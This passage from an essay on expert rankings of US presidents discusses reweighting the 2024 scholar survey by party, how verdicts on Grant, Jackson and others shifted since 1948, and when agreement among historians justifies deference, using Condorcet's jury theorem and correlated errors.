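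Some biases have little to do with party. A Hoover Institution article criticizes the 2024 ranking for recency bias because six of the top ten presidents come from the last third of the country's history. But Trump is also recent and ranked low, so scholars don't simply reward presidents they remember. Unfamiliarity with some presidents may matter more. Lindgren (2000), in *Ranking Our Presidents*, suspected that scholars rate Ulysses Grant, Coolidge and Harding more on received wisdom than on their records. He quotes the historian Robert Ferrell, who thought that even someone who had written a dozen books on the presidency would "almost have to guess" about some presidents.

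### Reweighting the 2024 survey

*Reweighting* means recomputing a survey's result as if the groups on its panel had different shares. To do it for the 2024 survey, one first needs the actual shares, which the published averages give away. Only certain values of p can turn the three party averages into the overall mean. Solving for Trump and Reagan gives a panel of about 8% Republicans, 60% Democrats and 32% independents and others. For Trump,

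0.08 × 31.38 + 0.60 × 6.66 + 0.32 × 13.96 ≈ 10.97

against a published 10.92. The same shares reproduce the published score of every other president to within half a point.

The results below give Republicans and Democrats half the weight each and leave out independents. Rottinghaus and Vaughn did not publish these results, which are calculated from their table.

| President | Published score | Published rank | Reweighted score | Reweighted rank |
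|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 93.9 | 1 | 94.5 | 1 |
| F. Roosevelt | 90.8 | 2 | 89.9 | 3 |
| Washington | 90.3 | 3 | 93.6 | 2 |
| Obama | 73.8 | 7 | 69.6 | 10 |
| Biden | 62.7 | 14 | 57.3 | 19 |
| Reagan | 61.6 | 16 | 69.6 | 9 |
| G. W. Bush | 40.4 | 32 | 47.5 | 28 |
| Buchanan | 16.7 | 44 | 15.4 | 45 |
| Trump | 10.9 | 45 | 19.0 | 44 |

Giving Republicans and Democrats equal weight and leaving out independents moves Trump out of last place. On a panel of only Republicans and Democrats, he passes Buchanan once Republicans make up about 36% of it. With equal weights, Reagan gains seven places but leads Obama by only 0.035 of a point. If independents are added back as a third group of equal weight, Obama moves ahead of Reagan again and Trump stays above Buchanan by less than a point.

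These numbers are less precise than they look. Allowing for rounding, all 45 Republican averages are multiples of one-sixteenth. Washington's 96.94 is 96 and 15/16, and Trump's 31.38 is 31 and 6/16. Averaging whole-number scores from 16 people always produces multiples of one-sixteenth, so the Republican half of the reweighted list almost certainly rests on 16 scholars.

The standard error of an average, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another, is

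SE = s / √n

where s is the spread of individual scores and n is the number of raters. Rottinghaus and Vaughn don't report the spread among Republicans, but the 2018 regression left a typical unexplained spread of about 16 points for post-war presidents. With 16 raters, that gives a standard error of 16/4, or 4 points. A range of two standard errors either way would be 8 points, which halves to 4 in the reweighted score because Republicans supply half of it. Reagan could therefore be anywhere from about 8th to 12th. On the same rough assumptions, the gap of 3.6 points between Trump and Buchanan has a standard error of about 3, and another 16 Republicans could plausibly have put Trump back at the bottom. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since Republican scholars disagreed about Trump so widely in 2018.

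The figure of 16 Republicans also helps show how many people took part. The survey report gives an official count of 154, but it shows 170 people naming Trump as one of the most polarizing presidents, 181 giving him a greatness score and 195 giving one to Washington. If 16 Republicans made up 8% of the panel, the panel had about 200 members, which fits these counts and the University of Houston's "nearly 200 responses" much better than 154 does. The project's party count, however, lists 15 Republicans. None of this changes the ranking much, but a model that tells a user "154 scholars" is repeating the number least consistent with the rest of the report.

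The stray score of 95.03 for Lincoln in the report's text is probably left over from the previous edition. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, that was his score in 2018.

Reweighting also shows how much of the Democratic advantage comes from the panel's politics. Natelson, a critic of the survey, calculated that Democrats who took office after 1909 have an average rank of 10.8, while the Republicans average 28.6, a gap of almost 18 places. Weighting Democratic and Republican scholars equally reduces the gap only to about 14 places, and it is still 8.5 places in the rankings of the Republican scholars alone. Those 16 Republicans ranked Franklin Roosevelt third, Truman seventh, Lyndon Johnson ninth, Hoover 35th and Harding 39th.

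So the overrepresentation of Democrats explains less than half of Natelson's gap. The rest could reflect what those presidents did, or assumptions that professors of both parties share. Reweighting the ratings by party would not remove the effect of shared assumptions.

### Other panels, other lists

Lindgren tried to balance the panel in advance. In 2000, he analyzed ratings by 78 scholars (30 historians, 25 political scientists and 23 law professors) for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, and *The Wall Street Journal*. Six consulting scholars had drawn up the lists of scholars to survey, aiming for about equal numbers on the left and the right. The organizers judged scholars' leanings by reputation and didn't ask them about their politics.

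Lindgren's ranking of presidents had a correlation of 0.94 with the 1996 ranking by Arthur Schlesinger Jr.'s mostly liberal panel, where 1 would mean an identical order. But Reagan came 8th on Lindgren's list, 17 places higher than on Schlesinger's, where he came 25th of 39. Two lists can have a very high correlation overall and still differ widely on the one president people are arguing about.

Academic field also made a difference. Law professors ranked Reagan 5th, political scientists 8th and historians 13th. Historians placed Bill Clinton eight places higher than law professors did. Politics probably also explains some of this, since Lindgren suspected that his historians were further to the left. Other differences look more like professional interest. Political scientists were harder than historians on presidents with major scandals. Law professors put Washington above Lincoln and rated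 James Madison, who did much to shape the Constitution, more favorably than political scientists did.

The sponsors repeated the survey in 2005 with 85 professors, and this time Lindgren asked about their politics and adjusted the averages to give each side equal weight. George W. Bush came 19th of 40, with 3.01 on a five-point scale. Taranto pointed out in *George W. Bush is "average," but far from ordinary* that hardly anyone thought Bush was average. Republican-leaning scholars ranked him the sixth-best president and Democratic-leaning ones the sixth-worst. Lyndon Johnson came 9th among Democrats, 31st among Republicans and 18th overall. An equally weighted mean is a fair summary when a panel disagrees mildly, but when the panel has split into two camps, the mean may describe an opinion that none of its members holds.

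Foreign scholars have less of a stake in American parties than American scholars do. *Presidents select* (Reisz, 2011) describes the first British survey, in which 47 specialists marked presidents out of 10 for vision, domestic leadership, foreign policy leadership, moral authority and the significance of their legacy. They put Franklin Roosevelt first. Reagan came 8th, higher than in most American surveys, and Carter came 18th, whereas C-SPAN's historians had placed him 25th two years earlier. Kennedy came only 15th, and the British were apparently less impressed by his speeches than Americans were. These rankings don't clearly suggest a left-wing or right-wing panel. The survey also used different criteria from the American ones, so the choice of panel may not explain all of the differences.

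These are the positions of three presidents in seven surveys:

| Survey | Panel | F. Roosevelt | Kennedy | Reagan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger Jr., 1996 | 32, mostly liberal historians | 2 (tie) | 12 | 25 |
| Federalist Society and *Wall Street Journal*, 2000 | 78 scholars, balanced by reputation | 3 | 18 | 8 |
| Federalist Society and *Wall Street Journal*, 2005 | 85 professors, parties weighted equally | 3 | 15 | 6 |
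| British specialists, 2011 | 47 | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| Siena, 2018 | 157 scholars | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| C-SPAN, 2021 | 142 historians and observers | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Presidential Greatness Project, 2024 | 154 or more scholars | 2 | 10 | 16 |

The surveys differ in their dates and questions as well as their panels. Siena's scholars, for instance, scored each president from 1 to 5 on twenty qualities, which the Siena College Research Institute weighted equally, according to *Siena's 6th Presidential Expert Poll 1982*. Still, Roosevelt has always ranked in the top three, while Reagan has ranged from 6th to 25th.

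The Washington Times (2025) reported that PragerU, a conservative media organization, had released its own ranking of U.S. presidents to correct what it called a "narrow, left-leaning perspective". In PragerU's *Presidential Rankings Survey*, 155 people from history, law, government, media and politics scored presidents from 0 to 10. Washington, Lincoln, Reagan and Coolidge received the highest scores.

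The blog post *More than politics* (2026) compares these scores with those of the political scientists surveyed in 2018. The Republicans among them, who study the presidency, agreed more with their Democratic colleagues (a correlation of 0.899) than with PragerU's panel (0.765). The biggest difference was over Coolidge, whom PragerU's panel scored almost 25 points higher after conversion to the same scale.

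According to the post, this is partly due to stronger conservatism, and partly because many of PragerU's raters were journalists, activists or talk show hosts and few of the academics seem to specialize in the presidency. The question may also have contributed, because PragerU asked its raters to keep certain principles in mind, starting with adherence to the Constitution, and the political scientists received no such instruction. The small number of Republicans in the 2018 survey would also have lowered their correlation slightly, though it should have done so in both comparisons.

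Rankings of presidents can change greatly when a survey asks experts to judge fidelity to the Constitution. Franklin's Opus, a nonprofit that works on history teaching, asked its experts how faithfully each president had executed the laws and obeyed the Constitution, whether he had promoted liberty, and how well he had led. According to the McConnell Center (2026), the top five were Washington, Grover Cleveland, Coolidge, James Monroe and Reagan, which left out both Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt.

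Panels can be unbalanced by race and sex as well as by party. By Lindgren's account, Schlesinger's 1996 panel included one woman and no members of racial minorities. The political scientist Ron Walters argued that Black and white scholars evaluate presidents differently, and that a president's treatment of excluded groups should count for more. If he was right, an almost entirely white panel would rate slaveholding presidents differently from a more racially mixed panel with the same party balance. Rottinghaus and Vaughn break down their results by party and ideology but not by race, so nobody can test this by reweighting their table.

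C-SPAN enlarged its panel from 91 members in 2017 to 142 in 2021, partly to make it more diverse. James Polk, who expanded the country through war with Mexico, fell from 14th to 18th. The change in a president's average between two surveys has two parts:

M₂ − M₁ = Σ (new share − old share) × old mean + Σ new share × (new mean − old mean)

Each sum runs over the groups on the panel. The first is the effect of inviting different people, and the second is the effect of people changing their minds. Without separate results for the old and new members, a reader can't tell which effect changed Polk's standing.

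The same problem arises outside politics. Every ten years the British magazine *Sight and Sound* asks critics, programmers and academics to list ten of the greatest films ever made, and it ranks films by the number of lists they appear on. In 2012, 846 people voted and Alfred Hitchcock's *Vertigo* won. In 2022 the magazine invited a larger and more varied electorate, 1,639 people voted, and Chantal Akerman's *Jeanne Dielman* rose from outside the top thirty to first place. Some longtime voters had surely come to admire it more, and many of the new ones presumably admired it already. A chatbot asked for "the greatest film according to critics" would have to change its answer whichever of these mattered more.

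### What equal weighting assumes

Giving each party half the weight assumes that a panel should be politically balanced. Lindgren was explicit that he wanted to know what scholarly opinion would look like if scholars were as politically mixed as the society around them.

The case for doing so begins with the difference between knowing the facts and deciding how to weigh them. A historian who has spent twenty years on Buchanan knows far more than other people about what he did in the winter of 1860, but that doesn't make her an authority on how much moral character should count against economic success. If scholars' weights go along with their politics, a panel's ratings depend partly on its party makeup, and therefore on who chose to become a professor. Uscinski told The Washington Times that Democrats outnumbered Republicans by eight to one among the political scientists and historians he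 worked with. The historian Jeff Kimball replied in the same article that everyone has a point of view, and that this doesn't make scholars incapable of detachment. The ratings of 19th-century presidents largely support Kimball's view, but scholars favor recent presidents of their own party by too much to ignore.

The argument against weighting the parties equally is that it doesn't account for what each scholar knows. In the reweighted 2024 list, each Republican's score counts roughly seven times as much as each Democrat's because of how the scholar votes. Weighting by knowledge would instead give Polk specialists more influence over Polk's score. Many scholars already limit themselves to presidents they know enough about. In 2024, 195 of them scored Washington, but only 166 scored William Henry Harrison.

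It is also unclear why an organizer should balance a panel by party rather than by race, academic field or nationality, each of which would produce a different list. Today's parties are an odd choice for judging John Tyler, who was expelled by the Whigs, a party that no longer exists. And the few Republicans in a political science association don't represent Republicans in general, as the comparison with PragerU's panel shows, so giving them half the weight doesn't make the result representative of the country.

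The most serious objection to equal weighting is that the midpoint between two groups need not be closer to the truth. Republican scholars may go easy on Trump out of loyalty, in which case equal weighting raises the influence of that bias from 8% of the panel to 50%. But the same gap in scores could arise because Democratic scholars mark him down out of hostility, and then equal weighting corrects an error.

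Reweighting is more useful for testing how much a particular claim depends on the panel. In 2024, the same forty presidents outscored Trump among Republican, Democratic and independent respondents, so he would rank in the bottom five under any weighting of the three groups. Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt would also remain the top three under any weighting. But whether Trump or Buchanan ranks last depends on who responded to the survey.

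## Why expert rankings change over time

In 1948, Arthur Schlesinger Sr. polled scholars, who rated Ulysses S. Grant a failure and ranked him 28th of 29 presidents. In 2024, Rottinghaus and Vaughn's panel ranked him 17th of 45. Grant died in 1885, so the change came from the people judging him and the presidents they compared him with.

Ranks from lists of different lengths need a common scale. If N is the number of presidents on a list, a president's position is

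P = (N − rank) / (N − 1)

which is the share of the other presidents who rank below him. First place gives 100% and last place 0%. The table applies the formula to the three Schlesinger polls and the 2024 survey.

| President | 1948 (of 29) | 1962 (of 31) | 1996 (of 39) | 2024 (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 1st (100%) | 1st (100%) | 1st (100%) | 1st (100%) |
| F. Roosevelt | 3rd (93%) | 3rd (93%) | 2nd, tied (97%) | 2nd (98%) |
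| Wilson | 4th (89%) | 4th (90%) | 7th (84%) | 15th (68%) |
| Jackson | 6th (82%) | 6th (83%) | 5th (89%) | 21st (55%) |
| Eisenhower | – | 22nd (30%) | 10th (76%) | 8th (84%) |
| A. Johnson | 19th (36%) | 23rd (27%) | 37th (5%) | 43rd (5%) |
| Grant | 28th (4%) | 30th (3%) | 33rd, tied (16%) | 17th (64%) |
| Buchanan | 26th (11%) | 29th (7%) | 38th (3%) | 44th (2%) |

A president's rank can fall without anyone thinking less of him, because newer presidents can be ranked above him. Nine of the 20 presidents above Andrew Jackson in 2024 weren't on the 1948 list. Among the 29 who were, Jackson fell from 6th to 12th and Woodrow Wilson from 4th to 8th, while Grant rose from 28th to 9th. Jackson's and Wilson's falls are therefore smaller than they appear in the table, and Grant's rise is larger.

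The Schlesingers also polled mainly historians, while Rottinghaus and Vaughn polled mainly political scientists. C-SPAN has asked much the same questions since 2000, and its surveys show smaller shifts in the same directions. Between 2000 and 2021, Grant rose from 20% to 56%, Jackson fell from 70% to 51% and Wilson fell from 88% to 72%.

### What moves a dead president

Scholars may find new evidence about a president or apply new standards to old evidence. Survey organizers may recruit different respondents. Later events can also change the comparison by giving scholars a worse scandal or a deeper crisis to measure an old one against.

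Dwight Eisenhower is the best example of new evidence changing a president's ranking. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Presidential Rating Game* quotes Schlesinger Jr., who attributed Eisenhower's large rise since 1962 to the opening of his papers, which showed that his "genial affability" in office had concealed an astute and purposeful leader. Scholars came to call this his "hidden-hand" presidency. C-SPAN's survey team, in a Time article reprinted by Brewminate (2025), linked his further rise of four places after 2000 to growing acceptance of that idea.

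The archives probably don't explain everything, though. Schlesinger listed several factors, and the political scientist Lawrence Jacobs, in The Minnesota Daily's *New poll ranks past, present presidents*, also attributed the changes only partly to new information. By 1982, three polls had already ranked Eisenhower between 9th and 11th. Scholars had seen some of his papers by then, but they had also lived through Vietnam and Watergate, which may have made a cautious president look better.

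Grant's rise owes much to a reassessment of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when the federal government tried to secure the rights of freed slaves. Many historians of the early 20th century described it as corrupt misrule forced on the white South. Later historians saw it as an attempt at racial equality that white violence helped to defeat, and they credited Grant with sending troops and prosecutors against the Ku Klux Klan. Presidents who obstructed or abandoned Reconstruction have fallen, as this explanation would predict. Andrew Johnson, who fought Congress over it, is now near the bottom, where Grant used to be. In The Conversation's *Presidential greatness is rarely fixed in stone*, the leadership scholar George Goethals notes that Rutherford Hayes and Grover Cleveland have also fallen, and he connects some of these declines with the failure to protect African Americans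 after Reconstruction.

Popular enthusiasm can't have started Grant's rise in C-SPAN's rankings. The historian Douglas Brinkley, who advises C-SPAN, said in 2021 that Grant was "having his Hamilton moment", a reference to the musical that revived Alexander Hamilton's reputation, but Grant had gained ten of his 13 places by 2009, six years before the musical opened. It is much harder to say how much of the rise came from new evidence and how much from new standards, because historians both learned more about what Reconstruction governments had done and came to care more about the people those governments were trying to protect.

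Jackson's fall in the rankings seems to reflect new standards more than new evidence. Historians knew about the Trail of Tears in 1948, but many gave it little weight. Schlesinger Jr.'s admiring *The Age of Jackson*, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 1946, hardly mentions Indian removal. When Jackson fell five places in C-SPAN's 2017 survey, more than any other president, the survey team's article in Time attributed his low score for equal justice largely to growing disapproval of his policies toward Native Americans. Goethals adds that other presidents who declined, including James Polk and Zachary Taylor, had links to efforts to extend slavery.

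Party loyalty can't explain Jackson's fall or Grant's rise. Jackson was a Democrat, yet in 2024 Democratic scholars ranked him 22nd and Republican scholars 12th. Democrats ranked Grant, a Republican, 14th, while Republicans ranked him 28th. Only about 16 Republicans took part, so their ranks are rough. Still, the pattern is what you'd expect if scholars disagree about how much racial justice should count and that disagreement now follows party lines.

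Another possible explanation for part of Jackson's fall in the rankings is historians' hostility to Donald Trump, who admires Jackson. In *Why Historians Have Abandoned the Presidency*, Eames recalls a 2020 meeting at which Daniel Feller, editor of Jackson's papers, accused fellow historians of smearing Jackson to attack Trump indirectly. The suspicion is not absurd, but Jackson had already lost five of the nine places he would lose by 2021 when C-SPAN published its 2017 survey, less than a month after Trump first took office. Trump's presidency might explain some of the other four, but so might the larger panel that C-SPAN used in 2021.

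Wilson's case resembles Jackson's. His administration extended segregation in federal offices, and between 2000 and 2021 he dropped 17 places for equal justice in C-SPAN's surveys, the largest fall in that category. Equal justice counts for only a tenth of the total score, so he must have lost ground in other categories too, unless the totals were so close that a small change could move him from 6th to 13th overall. In 2024 Republicans scored him 64.00 and Democrats 61.80, so whatever lowered his reputation seems to have affected both parties' views of him.

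Richard Nixon fell from 28th to 31st in the 2021 survey, possibly because of Trump's impeachment, which took place long after Nixon's death. Brinkley said that some participants had compared it with Watergate, and that the word "impeachment" probably lowered Nixon's ranking by a few places. This explanation is plausible but not much more, because one could just as easily have predicted that a second scandal would make the first look less exceptional.

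All four causes fit some presidents' changes in rank. George W. Bush rose from 36th in 2009 to 29th in 2021, or from 15% to 35% on the common scale. Public Seminar points to a reassessment of his response to the September 11 attacks. Another C-SPAN adviser, Richard Norton Smith, suggests a "boomerang effect", in which historians are too harsh on presidents who have just left office and relent once the partisan anger fades. Trump gave historians a new Republican to compare Bush with, and the panel had changed too. Separating these causes would require following the same scholars from survey to survey and asking why they changed their scores.

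Even then, comparing ranks across different surveys could badly mislead. In 2000, The Federalist Society's *Rating the Presidents of the United States, 1789-2000* placed Jackson 6th of 39, while C-SPAN placed him 13th of 41. The gap of 17 percentage points is nearly as large as his fall over two decades of C-SPAN surveys. The Federalist Society asked different scholars a different question, so comparing its result with C-SPAN's for 2021 would greatly exaggerate how much opinion had changed.

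### The argument from past change

A skeptic could use Grant and Jackson to argue against deferring to any ranking:

1. Between 1948 and 2024, expert verdicts on presidents changed a great deal.
2. Today's verdicts are no more secure than those of 1948 were.
3. So today's verdicts may also change a great deal.
4. A model should not treat a verdict as settled if it may change a great deal.
5. So a model should not treat today's expert verdicts as settled.

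Philosophers of science debate a similar argument, known as the *pessimistic induction*, that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false, since so many successful past theories did.

The first premise holds for only a minority of presidents. Among the 29 presidents on the 1948 list, the median change by 2024 was two places. Only five moved more than five places: Grant, Johnson, Cleveland, James Madison and Jackson. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.81, and Grant alone accounts for almost half of the squared differences that lower it. These figures come from the published ranks and compare different kinds of panel, which if anything should make opinion look less stable than it was.

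The top and bottom of the rankings have been especially stable. Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt held the top three places in 1948 and still do. Three of the bottom four presidents in 1948 (Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Harding) are still in the bottom four of the original 29. Smith said the stability at both ends stood out to him in C-SPAN's results.

This is a good but incomplete answer to the skeptic, because Grant was also at an extreme, ranking next to last in both 1948 and 1962. Jackson had been in the top six in every Schlesinger poll, and *Rating the Presidents* (Schlesinger, 1997) listed him, Polk and Wilson among nine presidents who had led the rankings for nearly half a century. All three, a third of that list, have since left the top ten, so decades of agreement did not guarantee that a verdict would last.

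Whether a verdict holds up under different standards is a better sign that it will last than its age. Buchanan's low ranking holds up, since he was near the bottom on all ten of the qualities in C-SPAN's survey. Jackson ranked 18th overall in 2017 but 38th for equal justice, so his position depended on how much that standard counted and was likely to fall once historians cared more about it. Grant's earlier ranking likewise depended on one view of Reconstruction. A model could apply this test before knowing which opinions will change.

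The fourth premise fails to distinguish two kinds of change. If historians revised their opinion of Grant because they understood Reconstruction better, that makes their present verdict more credible. It would be strange to trust them more if they had rejected the old account of Reconstruction but still called Grant a failure on the basis of that account. Past errors are a reason to hold today's verdicts less firmly, but they don't make the 2024 verdict as doubtful as the one it replaced.

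That reply is easiest to defend when new evidence changes the rankings. When standards change, the new verdict is a correction only if the new standards are better, and critics doubt that they are. The magazine Skeptic calls "presentism", the tendency to interpret the past in present terms, a major fault of presidential rankings, and points out that nobody can predict how today's norms will change. In 2001, only 35% of Americans supported same-sex marriage. A president who shared the majority's view then may look much worse to scholars fifty years later.

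The objection has some force, but less where rankings have changed most. Jackson's Indian removal bill passed the House of Representatives in 1830 by only a few votes, after fierce opposition. Historians who count removal heavily against him are therefore using a standard that many of his contemporaries held, though these historians may still be giving it the wrong weight.

So the skeptic's conclusion is too broad. A model can predict with some confidence that scholars will keep ranking Lincoln near the top and Buchanan near the bottom, but it should not treat Jackson's 21st place, or the order of two presidents separated by half a point, as a lasting finding.

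### A chatbot in 1948

Suppose someone had built a chatbot in 1948 and instructed it to defer to historians. It would have told every user who asked about Grant that he was a failure. Most of its designers would have thought this responsible, since the answer came from leading scholars rather than the chatbot's own opinions.

Reporting the 1948 poll would have been safer, because the report would still be true today and a later user would know from its date to look for a newer poll. But a user in 1948 would have had no newer poll to consult, and would probably have formed the same low opinion of Grant.

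The model would have helped more by explaining that historians blamed Grant for the scandals of his administration and that many also condemned Reconstruction, which he had enforced. A user could then have seen that the verdict depended partly on a view about the rights of Black Southerners. The model could also have mentioned dissent, such as W. E. B. Du Bois's *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), which argued that Reconstruction was a serious attempt at democracy and that the leading historians had distorted it. Any model trained on a wide range of texts could have drawn on the book, but one that tallied the opinions of prominent historians would have given it almost no weight.

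Asking the model for its own judgment might not have changed much. It would have learned about Grant mostly from the same historians, and could easily have repeated their conclusion as its own.

It is harder to tell whether the chatbot would also have slowed the revision. The Christian Science Monitor's *Rating our presidents* says the polls of 1948 and 1962 did much to settle academic opinion about how presidents rank, and Public Seminar argues that C-SPAN's rankings help to produce the reputations they are supposed to measure. Lindgren similarly suspects that scholars rely on received wisdom.

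A simple model shows how this could matter. Suppose that scholars base each new rating partly on a president's record and partly on his existing reputation, which gets a weight of a. If g₀ is the initial gap between his reputation and what the record alone would support, the gap after n surveys is

gₙ = aⁿ × g₀

After three surveys, an eighth of the gap remains if a is 0.5, and about half remains if a is 0.8. These values are invented, but they show that relying on reputation can delay a correction for a long time without preventing it. A chatbot that repeated the old verdict to millions of people, including the students who would become historians, could have raised a.

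A deferential chatbot would have had less influence on specialists who were reading the documents themselves, and they led the revision. Once the experts had changed their minds, the chatbot might have helped, because its makers can update it faster than schools replace their textbooks. Popular opinion still seems to lag. In 2024, 56 scholars named Grant as underrated and 70 named Jackson as overrated. The chatbot could therefore have delayed the start of the revision and then spread its results more quickly, but nobody knows which effect would have been larger.

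### Dates and unfinished records

Since 2000, C-SPAN has run its survey whenever the presidency has changed hands. It postponed the survey planned for 2025 after Trump returned to the White House, saying that with a former president back in office, the exercise would turn from historical analysis into "punditry".

Trump's score in the 2024 survey covers his first term and what he did after leaving office, but nothing from his second term, which began in January 2025 and is still under way. Scholars can reasonably judge a completed term, but it is too early for them to judge the whole of Trump's presidency. If a model gives his score without a date, users may think it covers both terms.

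Early verdicts can also change after a record is complete. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Politically Uncorrected Why George Bush Should Like Ike* (2007) recalls that neither the press nor scholars thought highly of Eisenhower while he was in office, and cites his later rise to caution against assuming that Bush's low standing would last. Barack Obama rose nine places in Rottinghaus and Vaughn's survey between 2015, when he was still president, and 2024. These changes are a reason to tell users that Trump's position is less secure than Buchanan's, but not to predict that Trump will rise, since early verdicts don't always improve with time.

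A model should therefore date every survey it reports and note if the subject's record is unfinished. Old rankings circulate easily without their dates. In August 2026 Trump posted a chart that placed him alone in a top category called "The Greatest", above Washington and Lincoln. *Trump ranks himself 'greatest' US president ever, above Lincoln, Washington* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the chart was an altered version of the ranking *Life* magazine published in 1948. Trump soon posted a revised chart that added Eisenhower, Reagan and other presidents missing from the first, according to *Trump Edits His List of Greatest US Presidents* (Gibbs, 2026).

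Following the rule adds one clause to the answer about the worst president: "In a survey from late 2023, before his second term, scholars gave Donald Trump the lowest average score of any president."

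## When agreement among experts is a reason to defer

A model can report the 2024 survey accurately without agreeing with it. Adopting the scholars' verdict because they hold it takes a further argument, which might go like this:

1. Presidential scholars know more of the relevant facts than the people who would defer to them.
2. They are better at judging presidents on the basis of those facts.
3. Their errors are largely independent, so many of them are unlikely to make the same mistake at once.
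4. Someone who defers to them could not do better by working out an answer alone.
5. So when the scholars agree, other people should adopt their verdict.

The argument for deferring to experts is convincing in medicine. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, points out that people believe far more than they could check, because "intellect is too small and life too short". It is rational for a patient to accept a radiologist's reading of an X-ray. But every premise of the argument is harder to defend when the question is evaluative and informed people disagree about it.

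### Knowing more and judging better

The first premise is largely true. A historian who specializes in Buchanan has read his letters and his cabinet's papers, and political scientists understand better than the public what a president can control. The main exceptions are obscure presidents, about whom even specialists may have to guess.

The second premise is much harder to check. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust, and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, credentials, signs of bias, and past record. He thinks past record may be the best. Almost nobody in 2001 could check a prediction that there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to. If an astronomer's earlier predictions of this kind came true, a novice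 has evidence of her expertise.

Historians have no such record on greatness, because no future event will show whether Andrew Jackson was a great president. Grant's rise in the rankings doesn't provide one either, since it is evidence against the scholars of 1948 only if the scholars of 2024 are right. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath making the same point about morality. McGrath says experts are easiest to identify when there is an uncontroversial, independent way to check who gets things right, and she finds no such check for moral expertise.

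Goldman also distinguishes a field's *primary* questions, which its researchers mainly want to answer, from *secondary* questions about the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it. "Was Jackson a great president?" would be a primary question. Secondary questions include what the evidence about Indian removal is and how historians have interpreted it. Historians are clearly experts on the secondary questions. The second premise is that they are also experts on the primary ones. This could be true, but a novice has little evidence for it beyond the historians' own confidence.

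### Condorcet's jury

The third premise gives agreement its force. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first *jury theorem*, a result about how the reliability of a group depends on its size. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it, the group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and each voter meets simple conditions of competence and independence. If n is an odd number of voters, and each has the same probability p of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

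P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A large group can be almost certain to get the answer right if each member is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, and almost certain to get it wrong if each member is slightly less accurate.

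An expert ranking survey averages scores instead of counting votes, but averaging works in much the same way. Some scholars will rate Grant too high and others too low, and these errors will mostly cancel out if they are independent and don't lean in one direction.

The competence condition matters a great deal. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows mathematically that the theorem's conclusion almost surely fails for an arbitrary sequence of independent voters, unless the better reasoners get enough extra weight. This favors polling experts if they are the better reasoners. But on a contested question, people who disagree about the answer often also disagree about who reasons well.

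### When the errors are shared

Scholars of the presidency read the same books, train in similar departments and review one another's work. One can think of each scholar's score for a president as

score = merit + shared error + individual error

assuming for now that there is such a thing as a president's true merit. Averaging more scores shrinks the individual errors toward zero, but it leaves the shared error exactly where it was.

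If r is the correlation between any two raters' errors, then n raters are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 154 raters and r = 0.2, that comes to 154 / 31.6, or about five. Adding more raters hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/r, and even a million scholars with the same correlation would be worth no more than five independent ones. At r = 0.05 the 154 are worth about 18, and at r = 0.5 about two.

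*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studies teams of AI models, uses the same quantity to approximate how often a majority is right:

P ≈ Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p) / n_eff))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If each of 154 independent voters is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 99% of the time. With r = 0.2, this falls to about 67%, which is not much better than asking one of them.

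A correlation of 0.2 doesn't require much copying. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) calculates the correlation between voters' errors in models where voters follow an opinion leader. In the simplest case, the leader is as accurate as everyone else, and each voter copies the leader with probability c and otherwise votes independently. Two voters' errors then have a correlation of c², so r = 0.2 if everyone copies about 45% of the time. When experts rank presidents, the "leader" could be a standard biography or an earlier ranking.

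Nobody knows the real value of r for presidential scholars, and it may be impossible to measure. Researchers can calculate how strongly weather forecasters' errors correlate because they know whether it rained. To do the same for scholars' ratings of Grant, they would need to know what score he deserved. Close agreement among the scholars doesn't help, because all 154 would give nearly identical scores whether they were right or had all learned the same mistake.

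A large panel can still be useful. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence a "notoriously violated" assumption and replace Condorcet's theorem with a more modest one, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In a later review, *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, the 1948 historians' opinions of Grant look far from independent, since most of them had learned the same account of Reconstruction. One can restore independence by taking that account as given and asking only how each historian reasoned from it. But anyone who reasoned well from a misleading account would probably have reached the wrong answer, so the competence condition then fails.

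### Do the numbers count?

Goldman considers whether a novice should trust a view more because more people hold it. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs.

Goldman shows why with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. Let H be some claim, and let X and Y be the events that two experts believe it. The strength of their joint testimony is the ratio

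[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first factor is the evidential weight of the first expert's belief. The second is the weight the other expert's agreement adds, and it equals 1, meaning she adds no evidence, whenever she is as likely to agree with her colleague when the colleague is wrong as when the colleague is right. Someone who repeats 40% of a colleague's opinions, whether true or false, also adds nothing, and Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

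Suppose a novice is undecided about a claim, and each expert is right five times out of six. If one expert endorses the claim, the novice should consider it about 83% likely. If a second expert agrees independently, the figure rises to 96%, but if she has copied the first, it stays at 83%.

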